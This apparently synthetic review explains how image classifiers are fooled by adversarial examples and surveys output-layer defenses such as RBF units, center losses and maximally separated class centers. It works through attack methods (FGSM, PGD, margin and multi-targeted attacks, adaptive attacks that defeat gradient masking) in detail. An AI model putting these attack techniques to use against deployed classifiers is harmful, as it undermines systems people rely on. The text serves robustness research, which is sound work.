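# Output-layer redesigns against adversarial examples: RBF units, class-center losses and error-correcting codes

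## Softmax outputs, adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks. Their layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers called the feature vector, and the last layer, called the output layer or head, turns the feature vector into one score per class. Anyone who can compute how the scores depend on the pixels can usually find a change to the picture, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

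Most successful defenses against adversarial examples change how networks are trained. A smaller line of work instead replaces the standard output layer with units that respond to distance from a stored template, with fixed points that represent the classes, or with long binary codewords. Several of these designs seemed robust until researchers tried different attacks, so understanding their history requires knowing what the standard output layer computes and how an attack works.

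### From features to probabilities

Take a picture of a cat, and suppose the network has reduced it to a feature vector of just two numbers, f = (2, 1). (Real networks use hundreds.) The standard output layer is linear: it stores one weight vector per class and scores each class by multiplying matching entries and adding up. Let the weights be (1, 1) for cat, (1, 0) for dog and (0, −1) for truck. The raw scores, called logits, come out as 3, 2 and −1. The softmax function then turns logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

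pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 3 | 20.09 | 0.721 |
| Dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.265 |
| Truck | −1 | 0.37 | 0.013 |

Training minimizes the softmax cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true class: here −ln 0.721, or about 0.33.

Dividing the top and bottom of the cat's probability by exp(3) gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴), where 1 and 4 are the cat's leads over dog and truck. The probability therefore depends only on the differences between logits, and adding 1,000 to all three would not change it. Stretching the feature vector to (4, 2) doubles the leads and raises the cat's probability to 0.88; at (20, 10) it is 0.99995. The loss keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it slightly by pushing features further out or enlarging the weights.

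With these weights, the classifier picks cat wherever the second feature is positive and the first plus twice the second is positive. That region is an unbounded wedge. The point (20, 10) may be far from every cat picture in the training set, but softmax still gives cat a probability near 1 there. Distance-based output layers were designed to prevent this high confidence far from the training data.

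### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one no experiment could refute the claim. In most work on output layers, the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong label, and the attacker may change every pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget.

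The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 color images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values from 0 to 255, and the standard budget of 8/255 (about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1) lets the attacker change each value by at most 8. Attackers are usually assumed to be white-box, meaning they know the network's design and all its weights. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where no one relies on keeping the method secret. They concede that real attackers are not bound by the pixel budget, but argue that a classifier that fails within it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

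In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why tiny pixel changes can fool a network. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 picture at ε = 8/255, that is about 96 times the average weight, although no single pixel has changed visibly. Neural networks are not linear, but they behave roughly linearly over short distances, which Goodfellow and colleagues thought was enough to make them vulnerable.

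### How the attacks work

Their argument leads straight to an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels, keep only the sign of each entry, and take one step of the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the picture and y is its true label. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1 (not comparable with 8/255), the method made one network misclassify 87.15% of test pictures, and the network assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

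One big step works well only if the loss is close to linear across the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The steps increase the loss, so "ascent" would be a more accurate word than "descent". An attacker usually starts from a random point within these limits and repeats the run from several others, because a run can end at a local maximum where the loss is lower than at other maxima.

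PGD can be run on any loss the attacker chooses, but the choice affects how well the attack works. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a wrong class's logit equals that class's probability, and with respect to the true class's logit it equals the true class's probability minus one. When the classifier is very confident in the true class, all of these gradients are close to zero. Taking the sign of the gradient keeps the attack's steps from shrinking, but once the values round to exactly zero, the attack has no direction to follow.

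The margin loss avoids this by using the logits directly:

margin loss = (highest wrong logit) − (true logit)

For the cat picture, the margin loss is 2 − 3 = −1, and it turns positive exactly when the classifier gets the picture wrong. Its gradient with respect to the two logits is always +1 and −1, however confident the network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared seven losses and found that the worst, cross-entropy, needed changes three times as large as the best, a version of the margin loss. Earlier literature had recommended cross-entropy most often. The gap is often small on ordinary networks, and *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two losses perform about equally on most models.

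An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, while a targeted one aims for a particular class t by raising its logit relative to the others. A multi-targeted attack runs once toward each wrong class and succeeds if any run does. Gowal and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why this helps. Moving the input to the right raises class 1, but never above the true class within the budget, while moving it to the left raises class 2 enough to overtake the true class. PGD on the margin loss raises whichever wrong class has the higher logit at its random starting point, so half the runs go right and fail. Two runs succeed 75% of the time, whereas one run per wrong class always succeeds. They also proved that the multi-targeted attack always finds the strongest allowed change for linear classifiers. No such proof exists for deep networks, though the attack still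 did better than ordinary PGD in their tests.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, explains that computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. In practice, people report the share that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack they tried. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

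Adversarial training is the defense that has held up best. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described it as choosing the network's weights to minimize the average loss, where the loss on each picture is the highest one an attacker can reach within the budget. In practice, this means running a PGD attack on every training batch against the current weights, then training on the resulting pictures. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2/255 each. The attack has to be strong. When they trained with FGSM at larger budgets, the network adapted to that one attack and showed no robustness to PGD. The network also has to be large, since small ones trained against PGD sometimes predicted a single class for every picture.

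Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Two years later, the multi-targeted attack of Gowal and colleagues reduced it to 44.03%. A drop of under two points after so much outside testing is a good sign. However, the defense lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network trained normally.

The current standard benchmark is RobustBench, a leaderboard set up by Croce and colleagues. It tests each entry with AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes (one on cross-entropy, one on a rescaled margin loss), a targeted attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and a black-box attack that queries the classifier without using gradients. The best known robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, achieved by a 2024 network from Bartoldson and colleagues that was adversarially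 trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. That network classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. A normally trained network on the same leaderboard scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack.

Some rankings give a higher figure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse the most robust model, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%. MeanSparse adds an operation to the Bartoldson network, and an attack adapted to that operation lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. Bunzel found 98 robust models on this leaderboard, none newer than 2024. Their accuracy on unaltered images averaged 7.6 points below that of comparable, normally trained networks.

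### Gradient masking, and the case of defensive distillation

Gradient-based attacks use the gradient to find adversarial examples. If a defense spoils the gradient without removing those examples, the attacks fail and the classifier looks robust. This is called gradient masking, and its first famous case occurred at the softmax.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a network with a softened softmax, which divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before exponentiating. A second network with the same architecture then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities, also at temperature T, and classifies new images at T = 1. On one of their networks, an attack's success rate fell from 95% to under 0.5%. They reported that the method shrank the gradients attackers use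 by a factor of 10³⁰ and attributed the gain to this.

The shrinkage was a side effect of dividing the logits by 100 during training, because the network compensates by making them about 100 times larger. In the cat example, the logits would become 300, 200 and −100. Dividing them by 100 gives the same 72% for cat as before. Without the division, the dog's probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, close to the smallest positive value a 32-bit number can hold. The computer rounds the cat's probability to exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy almost disappears. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the effect on handwritten digits. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in a normal network and to 482 in a distilled one.

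Carlini and Wagner took an existing attack that alters as few pixels as possible, divided the logits by T before the softmax, and made two other small changes. Its success rate on the distilled network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%. The same modified attack succeeded on only 86% of pictures against an undistilled network, so distillation gave no protection against it. In their longer paper of the same year, attacks built on the margin loss succeeded on every picture they tried, for both digits and CIFAR-10. FGSM still failed on distilled networks even after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why.

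Carlini and Wagner had used what is now called an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the particular defense. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), they did the same to ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. They wrote new losses that rewarded fooling the classifier and the detector at once, and all ten methods failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single conference. Seven relied on gradients being unusable to an attacker, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on this.

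The same paper lists signs that a defense is masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM beats PGD. More steps should never hurt, so the longer attack is probably stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not lower accuracy.
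- Accuracy stays above zero even with an unlimited budget, when the attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else.

Robustness at an impossibly large perturbation budget is the easiest sign of a flawed evaluation to check from a published table. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each by more than 0.5 can turn every picture the same gray, leaving a classifier nothing to tell them apart. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

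The list does not catch every case, and a defense that shows one of the signs may still have some real robustness. One RobustBench entry replaces the usual activation functions with a rule that keeps only the largest few values. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.50%, but AutoAttack's black-box component had done far better than the white-box ones. Thirty restarts of the black-box attack lowered the accuracy to 7.40%, and an adaptive attack on another network with the same rule left that network with 0.16%.

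## 1998 to 2018: RBF units as output layers

A softmax output layer can give a probability near 1 to a point far from all the training data. A radial basis function (RBF) unit cannot. It stores a template w, which is a point in the same space as its input f, and its response depends only on the distance between the two. The most common form is Gaussian:

response = exp(−β‖f − w‖²)

Here ‖f − w‖² is the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between matching entries, and β sets how fast the response fades with distance. If the template for "cat" is exactly at the feature vector of the earlier cat picture, (2, 1), and β = 1, the response at (2, 1) is 1. At (20, 10), where softmax gave cat a probability of 0.99995, the squared distance is 18² + 9² = 405, and the response is e⁻⁴⁰⁵, which is effectively zero.

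### LeNet-5's bitmap templates

RBF output units are older than the study of adversarial examples. LeNet-5, which Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1998 to read handwritten characters, ended in ten of them, one per digit. The layer below produced 84 numbers x, and each output unit computed their squared distance from its template, without the exponential:

yᵢ = Σⱼ (xⱼ − wᵢⱼ)²

A large output meant a bad fit, so the network chose the class with the smallest output.

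The designers drew the templates by hand. Each was a picture of its character on a 7-by-12 grid, with each of the 84 cells set to +1 or −1. They could have used random strings or an error-correcting code instead, and they acknowledged that the pictures did little to help read single digits. The pictures helped in reading text, because a capital O, a lowercase o and a zero have similar templates. An ambiguous mark lands near all three, and a program that uses linguistic context can then pick the most likely one. The more common "1 of N" code would give each class a template with one entry on and the rest off. Every pair of templates would then be equally far apart, so similar characters would no longer have similar templates.

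They had two other reasons to avoid a 1 of N code. First, with more than a few dozen classes, each unit in the layer below the output would have to be off almost all the time, which the sigmoid units used then did badly. Second, a document reader has to reject marks that are not characters. An RBF unit is active only in a limited region of its input space, so strange marks are more likely to fall outside it.

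The simplest training loss was the squared distance to the correct template. This works while the templates stay fixed, but if they can move, the network can reach zero loss by making all of them identical and mapping every picture to that one point. A second loss, with c as the correct class, prevented this by also pushing the wrong templates away:

loss = y_c + log(e^−λ + Σᵢ e^−yᵢ)

The constant e^−λ stands for an extra "rubbish" class of inputs that are not characters. LeNet-5 misclassified 0.95% of the test digits in MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits that became the standard small benchmark. Each digit is a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values.

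Expanding the square shows how close this layer is to a linear one:

‖x − w‖² = ‖x‖² − 2w·x + ‖w‖²

The squared distance between the layer's input x and a class template w is ‖x‖² − 2w·x + ‖w‖². The first term is the same for every class, and the last is 84 for every template made of 84 entries of ±1, so the closest template is also the one with the largest weighted sum w·x. Without the rubbish term, the loss is softmax cross-entropy with weights 2w. LeNet-5's output layer therefore behaves differently from a linear layer with fixed weights only if something uses the distance itself, for example to reject an input.

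According to *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018), a 2003 variant of LeNet-5 with a softmax output was slightly more accurate and trained faster than the RBF version, and RBF output layers then disappeared from deep learning.

### The linearity argument on 784 pixels

Interest in RBF units as a defense began with Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on the linear behavior of neural networks. Their MNIST experiments allowed each pixel to change by up to ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than the 8/255 usual for CIFAR-10. People can still read the altered digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank.

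Suppose a linear unit takes all 784 pixels as input, with weights of average absolute value 0.02. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.25 can shift the unit's score by 0.25 × 784 × 0.02 = 3.92. If the score is the difference between two classes' logits, this shift changes the odds between them by a factor of about 50. On a 14 by 14 image, with weights of the same size, the shift would be 0.98.

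In this example, two RBF units have templates A and B, in which every pixel is either ink (1) or blank (0). The templates differ in 100 of the 784 pixels, and β = 0.1. The image starts out identical to template A, and the attacker tries two changes at ε = 0.25.

| Image | Squared distance to A | Response of A | Squared distance to B | Response of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 0.00005 |
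| 100 pixels moved toward B | 6.25 | 0.54 | 56.25 | 0.0036 |
| All 784 pixels moved away from A | 49 | 0.0074 | 99 | 0.00005 |

An attacker can push the correct RBF unit's output close to zero but cannot make a wrong unit's output high. A linear unit lacks this protection because its score keeps rising as its input moves in the direction of its weights.

The example favors the RBF units, because real digits do not match a template exactly. When β is the same for both units, the gap between the two squared distances is a linear function of the pixels, by the same expansion as for LeNet-5. In the example, moving 100 pixels toward B reduced the gap from 100 to 50. A digit written in an unusual hand might start with a gap of only 40, and the same change would then cause it to be classified as B. The reduction still grows with the number of pixels in which the templates differ.

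The claim that RBF units make fewer errors under attack needs to be tested separately from the claim that they are less confident in the errors they make. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, but they meant only that the networks have low confidence when they are fooled.

### The 2014 experiment

They trained an RBF network with no hidden layers on MNIST, so that it compared its templates directly with the pixels, and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.25. The table compares it with their other MNIST results for the same attack and ε. Softmax regression is a softmax output layer applied directly to the pixels, and maxout is a type of deep network.

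| Classifier | Error under attack | Average confidence on mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network trained on FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network's average confidence on unaltered digits was 60.6%, while its confidence on the altered digits that fooled it was 1.2%. For a Gaussian unit, these responses correspond to β‖x − w‖² values of 0.5 and 4.4, so the altered digits were much further from any template.

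The evidence for fewer errors is weak. The RBF network got more than half of the digits wrong, about three times as many as the maxout network trained on FGSM examples. Goodfellow and colleagues gave no error rate for the RBF network on unaltered digits, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes the attack caused.

The drop in confidence is large, but it comes from a single attack, FGSM, which isn't designed to produce confident errors. Against an RBF network, FGSM can raise the loss by moving the image away from the correct template without moving it closer to any other (the last row of the worked example). An attacker who wanted a confident error would instead take many steps toward a particular wrong template. Low confidence also protects a system only if a later component acts on it.

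Another experiment in the paper bears on how linear the RBF network was. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to several MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever any class got a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the samples, or 68% when independent sigmoid units (one yes-or-no probability per class) replaced the softmax. Softmax regression made errors on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. This is good evidence that RBF units have low confidence far from the data, but the noise was not designed to fool the classifiers as an attack would be.

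They also tested the two shallow classifiers on adversarial examples made for a deep maxout network. When the maxout network and softmax regression were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. The RBF network agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time, so Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that it had a strong linear component too. One reason to expect this is that expanding the squared distance gives a term that is linear in the input.

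Goodfellow and colleagues thought RBF units were weak for the same reason they were cautious. An RBF unit responds only around one point, so it misses a digit that has shifted or changed shape. A linear unit responds to every input in a certain direction, so it catches most examples of a class along with many inputs from outside it. Stacking RBF-like layers might have fixed the RBF unit's problem, since lower layers could learn to cancel such changes. They tried several deep networks with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, but every one that resisted adversarial changes had a high error even on its training set. A Gaussian unit is almost flat far from its template, so its gradient there gives little indication of which way to move the template.

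### Deep-RBF networks and the option to reject

Habib Zadeh and colleagues kept ordinary layers below and put RBF units only at the output, as LeNet-5 had. If f(x) is the feature vector, the distance to class k is

d_k(x) = ‖A_kᵀ f(x) + b_k‖ₚᵖ

where the matrix A_k and the vector b_k are learned for each class. The exponent p is 1 (add up absolute values) or 2 (add up squares). With p = 2, this is a squared distance from a class center, stretched differently in different directions. LeNet-5 is the special case with no stretching. Because each class can have its own A_k, the boundary between two classes no longer has to be flat.

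To avoid the flat regions of the Gaussian, they trained on the distances directly, with a loss borrowed from metric learning (the study of how to learn useful distances):

loss = d_y + Σ_{j≠y} max(0, λ − d_j)

The loss pulls the feature vector toward the true class and pushes every other class out to a distance of at least λ, usually 550. If a cat picture has distances of 40 to cat, 600 to dog and 300 to truck, the loss is 40 + 0 + 250 = 290. The pull toward the correct template never fades in this loss, whereas in LeNet-5's second loss it fades once the correct class is clearly the nearest and within λ, because the two terms nearly cancel.

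At test time the network picks the class with the smallest distance, unless that distance exceeds a threshold T, in which case it rejects the input. A smooth version of the loss gives a formula for T, which is about half of λ when λ is large (275 for λ = 550). Habib Zadeh and colleagues compared the RBF network with a softmax network on three clusters of points on a plane. The softmax network, set to reject inputs when its confidence was below 90%, rejected only points near the borders between classes. The RBF network also rejected large areas with no training points.

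All their experiments used MNIST and a small network with two convolutional layers and ten features. Without rejection, the best RBF version was 99.23% accurate, against 99.06% for the same network with a softmax output. For the attacks, they tightened the rejection threshold until accuracy on unaltered digits dropped to 98% or 95%. They also trained some versions with random noise added to the pixels.

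Habib Zadeh and colleagues attacked the first 100 test digits using the software package Foolbox with its default settings. They used FGSM, an iterative version of it, and an attack that follows the gradient itself rather than its sign. Each attack targeted the nine wrong digits in turn. The table gives the average number of the nine that the attack reached per image.

| Network | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Gradient attack |
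| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax output | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| RBF output, 98% accuracy | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.60 |
| RBF output, 95% accuracy | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.25 |
| RBF output, noise in training, 98% accuracy | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| RBF output, noise in training, 95% accuracy | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The softmax row shows that the attacks were weak, so their failure is little evidence that the RBF network with noise in training and a strict threshold is as hard to fool as it looks. The softmax network had no defense, yet iterative FGSM reached only about one wrong digit in nine, fewer than the single-step attack. Two years earlier, Carlini and Wagner's attacks had succeeded on every MNIST picture they tried. Against the RBF network trained without noise, iterative FGSM reached almost four times as many wrong digits as against softmax, although it needed larger changes.

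Habib Zadeh and colleagues also reported a confidence ratio, the average confidence on the original digits divided by the average confidence on the successful adversarial ones. It was about 2 for softmax and reached 10¹¹⁶ and more for RBF networks under FGSM. The ratio depends on the scale of the distances. Confidence here is exp(−d), so a ratio of 7 × 10¹¹⁶ means a difference of about 269 in distance. Habib Zadeh and colleagues showed that changing λ rescales the best distances without changing the classifier's decisions. With λ = 5.5 instead of 550, the same network would have a ratio of about 15.

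Even in these units, the gap was not always large. Under iterative FGSM, the RBF network trained without noise, which had 98% accuracy, had a ratio of 207, corresponding to a difference in distance of only about 5. At least some of those adversarial digits must have been nearly as close to the wrong class as real digits were to the right one, which is the kind of confident error RBF units were supposed to rule out.

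Habib Zadeh and colleagues also ran L-BFGS, an older and stronger attack that searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The average change (root mean square over the pixels) was 0.049 for the softmax network and 0.072 for the RBF network at 98% accuracy. With noise in training, the figures were 0.075 and 0.116. The attack therefore needed changes about 1.5 times as large against an RBF output, a much smaller advantage than under the other attacks. They added that the altered digits often looked like the target digit and sometimes had become it.

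The average change was smaller at 95% accuracy (0.063) than at 98%. It should not have been, because the stricter threshold shrinks the region the attacker has to reach. Either the attack missed smaller changes at 98%, or it succeeded on fewer and easier images at 95%. In both cases, the average does not measure how far the digits are from the nearest error.

The targeted attacks dealt with the rejection rule indirectly, because moving toward a wrong class also lowers the distance that the threshold checks. The untargeted attacks ignored the rule and only lowered the score of the correct class, so they usually ended in the rejected region and counted as failures. An attacker who knew the rule would run PGD directly on the distance d_t for each wrong class t, until d_t was below both the threshold and every other distance. Habib Zadeh and colleagues did not run that attack, and no one else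 seems to have published one against their design since.

The shallow RBF network in the 2014 experiment measured the distance from an image's pixels to the templates, so the perturbation budget limited how much that distance could change. In a Deep-RBF network, the pixels first pass through ordinary layers, which can amplify a small change before any RBF unit measures a distance.

### Infinity-norm units inside the network

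de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, took the opposite route and built every layer from RBF-like units. These RBFI units replace the sum over inputs with a maximum (the I stands for the infinity norm, which is the largest single difference):

response = exp(−maxᵢ (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²)

The factors uᵢ control how much each input affects a unit, and can exclude some inputs entirely. Because only the largest difference counts, an attacker gains nothing by making small changes to many inputs. With 784 inputs and all weights or factors set to 1, a linear unit's output can change by up to 784 times the change per pixel. The maximum is about 24 times for a Gaussian RBF unit and about 0.86 times for an RBFI unit, whose maximum doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

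These units are hard to train for the same reason Goodfellow and colleagues had failed, which is that the exponential is almost flat far from a unit's center. At a scaled squared distance of 10, its slope is about 0.00005. During training only, De Alfaro replaced this slope with a function that falls off slowly and is still 0.30 at that distance, and made a similar change to the maximum. The accuracy of one four-layer network on MNIST rose from 86.35% to 96.79%.

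The attacks used ε = 0.3 and looked for any wrong label. There was no rejection rule to know about.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard (ReLU units) | 98.62% | 1.98% | 0.06% | 67.40% |
| RBFI units | 96.96% | 94.90% | 93.27% | 93.32% |

The PGD attack had 100 steps and 20 random restarts, yet it left the standard network with 67.40% accuracy when a single FGSM step left it with 1.98%, so something was wrong with this version of PGD. De Alfaro attributed the problem to the attack following the gradient itself, which concentrated the changes on the pixels with the largest slopes instead of moving every pixel by the full budget. The attack's result on the RBFI network is therefore weak evidence. De Alfaro also suspected that the gradient near real digits is a poor guide to where an RBFI network's adversarial examples are, and noted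 that defensive distillation had the same property, which is called gradient masking.

In the follow-up, *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold (2019) renamed the units MWD, for "max of weighted distance", and computed guarantees instead of relying on attacks. Starting from the range of values an attacker could give each pixel, they calculated the lowest and highest output of every unit, layer by layer. If every combination of outputs within the final ranges gives the correct digit, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. In a linear unit the ranges of all the inputs add up and soon become too wide to be useful, but in an MWD unit they do not add.

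The strongest result for RBF-like units from these years is for networks without convolutions on MNIST. Their accuracy was provably above 83% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 20% of its range, while simple attacks brought standard networks below 5%. MNIST pixels are nearly always ink or blank, so a unit can ignore moderate changes. Agrawal and colleagues left convolutional networks for future work.

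### Later tests

A guarantee gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound, and the two can be far apart. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) combines learned templates with an RBF classifier. At ε = 1.0, the middle of its three budgets, one version kept 63.8% accuracy under attack, but the guarantee covered 15.5% of the test inputs. At the largest budget, the figures were 46.2% and 0.2%.

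*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test, and it uses templates in pixel space, as the shallow network of 2014 did. Its classifiers score each class with a weighted sum of responses, one for every training image. With a Gaussian kernel, each response is an RBF unit whose template is a training image. Under AutoAttack and a black-box attack on five image datasets, including CIFAR-10, these classifiers were consistently more robust than normally trained neural networks, in some cases by 40 percentage points. On FashionMNIST (small gray pictures of clothing), the typical image was even harder to attack than it was for a network adversarially trained at 8/255.

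This result supports the claim about fewer errors, with no rejection rule involved. It depends on the settings, since an earlier study found Gaussian classifiers of this kind not robust, and Yadav and colleagues attribute their result with the Gaussian kernel to proper tuning. None of this evidence comes from RBF units on top of a deep network, and no paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have revived or attacked the Deep-RBF design with its rejection threshold.

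## 2016 to 2019: losses that pull features toward class centers

Deep-RBF networks compute the distance to each class in the output layer, but another group of researchers put it into the training loss. Their losses pull each image's feature vector toward its class center, a point in feature space that stands for the class. The idea came from face recognition and was at first unrelated to adversarial attacks.

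### The center loss

A face recognition system has to compare photos of people who were not in its training set, so an output layer with one score per known person is of little use. The system instead compares feature vectors and treats two photos as showing the same person if their vectors are close. This works only if all photos of one person produce similar vectors, and softmax cross-entropy does little to make them similar. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed the problem in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition* by training a digit classifier with only two features and plotting each digit as a point. The ten classes were separate, but the points within each class were widely scattered.

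They added the center loss, which for a picture with feature vector f and true class y is

center loss = ½‖f − c_y‖²

where c_y is the center of class y. Ideally, c_y would be the average feature vector of the whole class, but the features change at every training step, and averaging over the full training set each time would take too long. Wen and colleagues instead updated each center from the current batch:

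c ← c − α · Σᵢ(c − fᵢ) / (1 + n)

The sum runs over the n pictures of that class in the batch. If the cat center is at (1, 1) and the batch contains one cat, with feature vector (3, 1), the fraction is (−2, 0)/2 = (−1, 0). With α = 0.5, the center moves to (1.5, 1). An α below 1 reduces how far a few mislabeled pictures can move the center.

The center loss doesn't work alone. As with RBF templates that can move, a network can bring the loss to zero by shifting every feature vector and every center to the same point. Wen and colleagues therefore kept the cross-entropy, which holds the classes apart, and added the center loss to it with a weight λ:

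loss = softmax cross-entropy + λ · center loss

They tested this on Labeled Faces in the Wild, where the task is to decide whether two photos show the same person. A network trained with cross-entropy alone was right 97.37% of the time. Adding the center loss with λ = 0.003 raised this to 99.28%.

### The 2018 robustness claim

Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018), in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*, proposed that the same combination would help against adversarial examples, reasoning that compact, well-separated classes leave fewer low-probability "pockets" between them where adversarial examples can lie. With λ = 1, they compared three network designs on CIFAR-10, trained with and without the center loss. The table gives accuracy under attack.

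| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, with center loss | Carlini–Wagner, cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner, with center loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 8.47% | 27.61% | 8.98% | 47.06% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.81% | 29.26% | 0.00% | 59.57% |
| DenseNet-40 | 0.29% | 23.91% | 0.00% | 0.18% |

The Carlini–Wagner columns are a reason for doubt. The original attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works, so given enough steps it should succeed on every picture. An accuracy of 59.57% probably means the search failed. On DenseNet-40, where the search worked, the center loss raised accuracy by 0.18 points.

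Agarwal and colleagues trained five networks of each kind and found most of the gains statistically significant, but a significance test can't detect an attack that fails the same way every time. None of their attacks used a loss involving the centers. The center loss made almost no difference on ResNet-18 under a black-box attack that changes a single pixel (84.68% against 84.16%).

### Spreading the centers as far apart as possible

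The center loss learns the positions of the centers during training. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, asked where the centers should be. They started from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a statistical method that models each class as a Gaussian cloud of points. If the clouds are round and equally wide, and the classes are equally common, LDA assigns a point to the class with the nearest center. Efron (1975) showed that on such data, logistic regression (softmax with two classes) needs more training examples than LDA to reach the same error rate.

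Pang and colleagues calculated how far a random point of one class is, on average, from the boundary with another class:

average distance = √(2/π) · exp(−Δ²/8) + (Δ/2) · [1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2)]

Here Δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the two centers, which is the distance in standard deviations of the clouds, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. For Δ above 10, the result is almost exactly Δ/2, because nearly every point is close to its own center and the boundary lies halfway between the centers. The classifier is therefore weakest between its two closest centers, and the best arrangement makes the smallest distance between any two centers as large as possible.

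Moving all the centers outward would increase every distance without limit, so the problem needs a fixed length. Let the L centers μ₁, …, μ_L all have length C. (The 2018 paper writes C for the squared length.) The squared length of their sum cannot be negative:

‖μ₁ + … + μ_L‖² = L·C² + Σ_{i≠j} μᵢ·μⱼ ≥ 0

The last sum has L(L−1) terms and must be at least −L·C², so the average inner product between two different centers is at least −C²/(L−1). The largest inner product cannot be below the average. No arrangement can therefore do better than having every pair at exactly

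μᵢ·μⱼ = −C²/(L−1)

which also forces the centers to sum to zero. Since μᵢ·μⱼ is C² times the cosine of the angle between the two centers, making the largest inner product as small as possible makes the smallest angle as large as possible. The distance follows by expanding the square:

‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² = C² + C² + 2C²/(L−1) = 2C²·L/(L−1)

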